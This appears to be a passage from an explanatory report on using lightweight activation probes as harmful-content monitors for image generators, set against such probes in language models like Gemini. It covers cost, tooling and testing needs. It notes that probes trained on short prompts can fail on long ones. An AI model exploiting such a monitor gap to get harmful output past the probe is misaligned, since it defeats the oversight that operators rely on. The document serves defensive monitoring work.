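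An image company could copy the arrangement used with Gemini, with a probe that takes little compute for clear cases and a slower check for doubtful ones. It could also stop a harmful image before the last denoising step. Image services normally show nothing until the picture is finished, whereas a chat service may already have shown part of an answer by the time its monitor flags it.

The company would need to test the probe on long prompts as well as short ones. In Qwen-Image, template tokens receive most of the image-to-text attention when prompts are short, but much less when they are long. A probe trained only on short prompts could therefore fail on long ones, as Gemini's early probes did.

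Probes may save less money in image generation than in language models, which could help explain the lag. Kramár and colleagues note that checking every conversation with an equally capable language model could double the cost. A small image classifier runs once on the finished picture, after the denoising network has run perhaps 28 times, so replacing the classifier with a probe saves little. A probe would save more for a company like OpenAI, which uses a reasoning model to check its images.

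Tools and access probably matter too. Language-model researchers share mature software for reading and changing activations, such as TransformerLens and NNsight. Prakash and colleagues describe the tools for image models as fragmented, partly because researchers must handle text encoders, guidance, decoders and many denoising steps.

The largest language model in AxBench is smaller than FLUX.1, so model size matters less to this comparison than one might expect. But Google and Reflection AI tested their monitors on their own large models, while much of the image research still uses Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5, which are far smaller. A company with a newer image model would therefore have to repeat many of the basic tests before relying on a probe.
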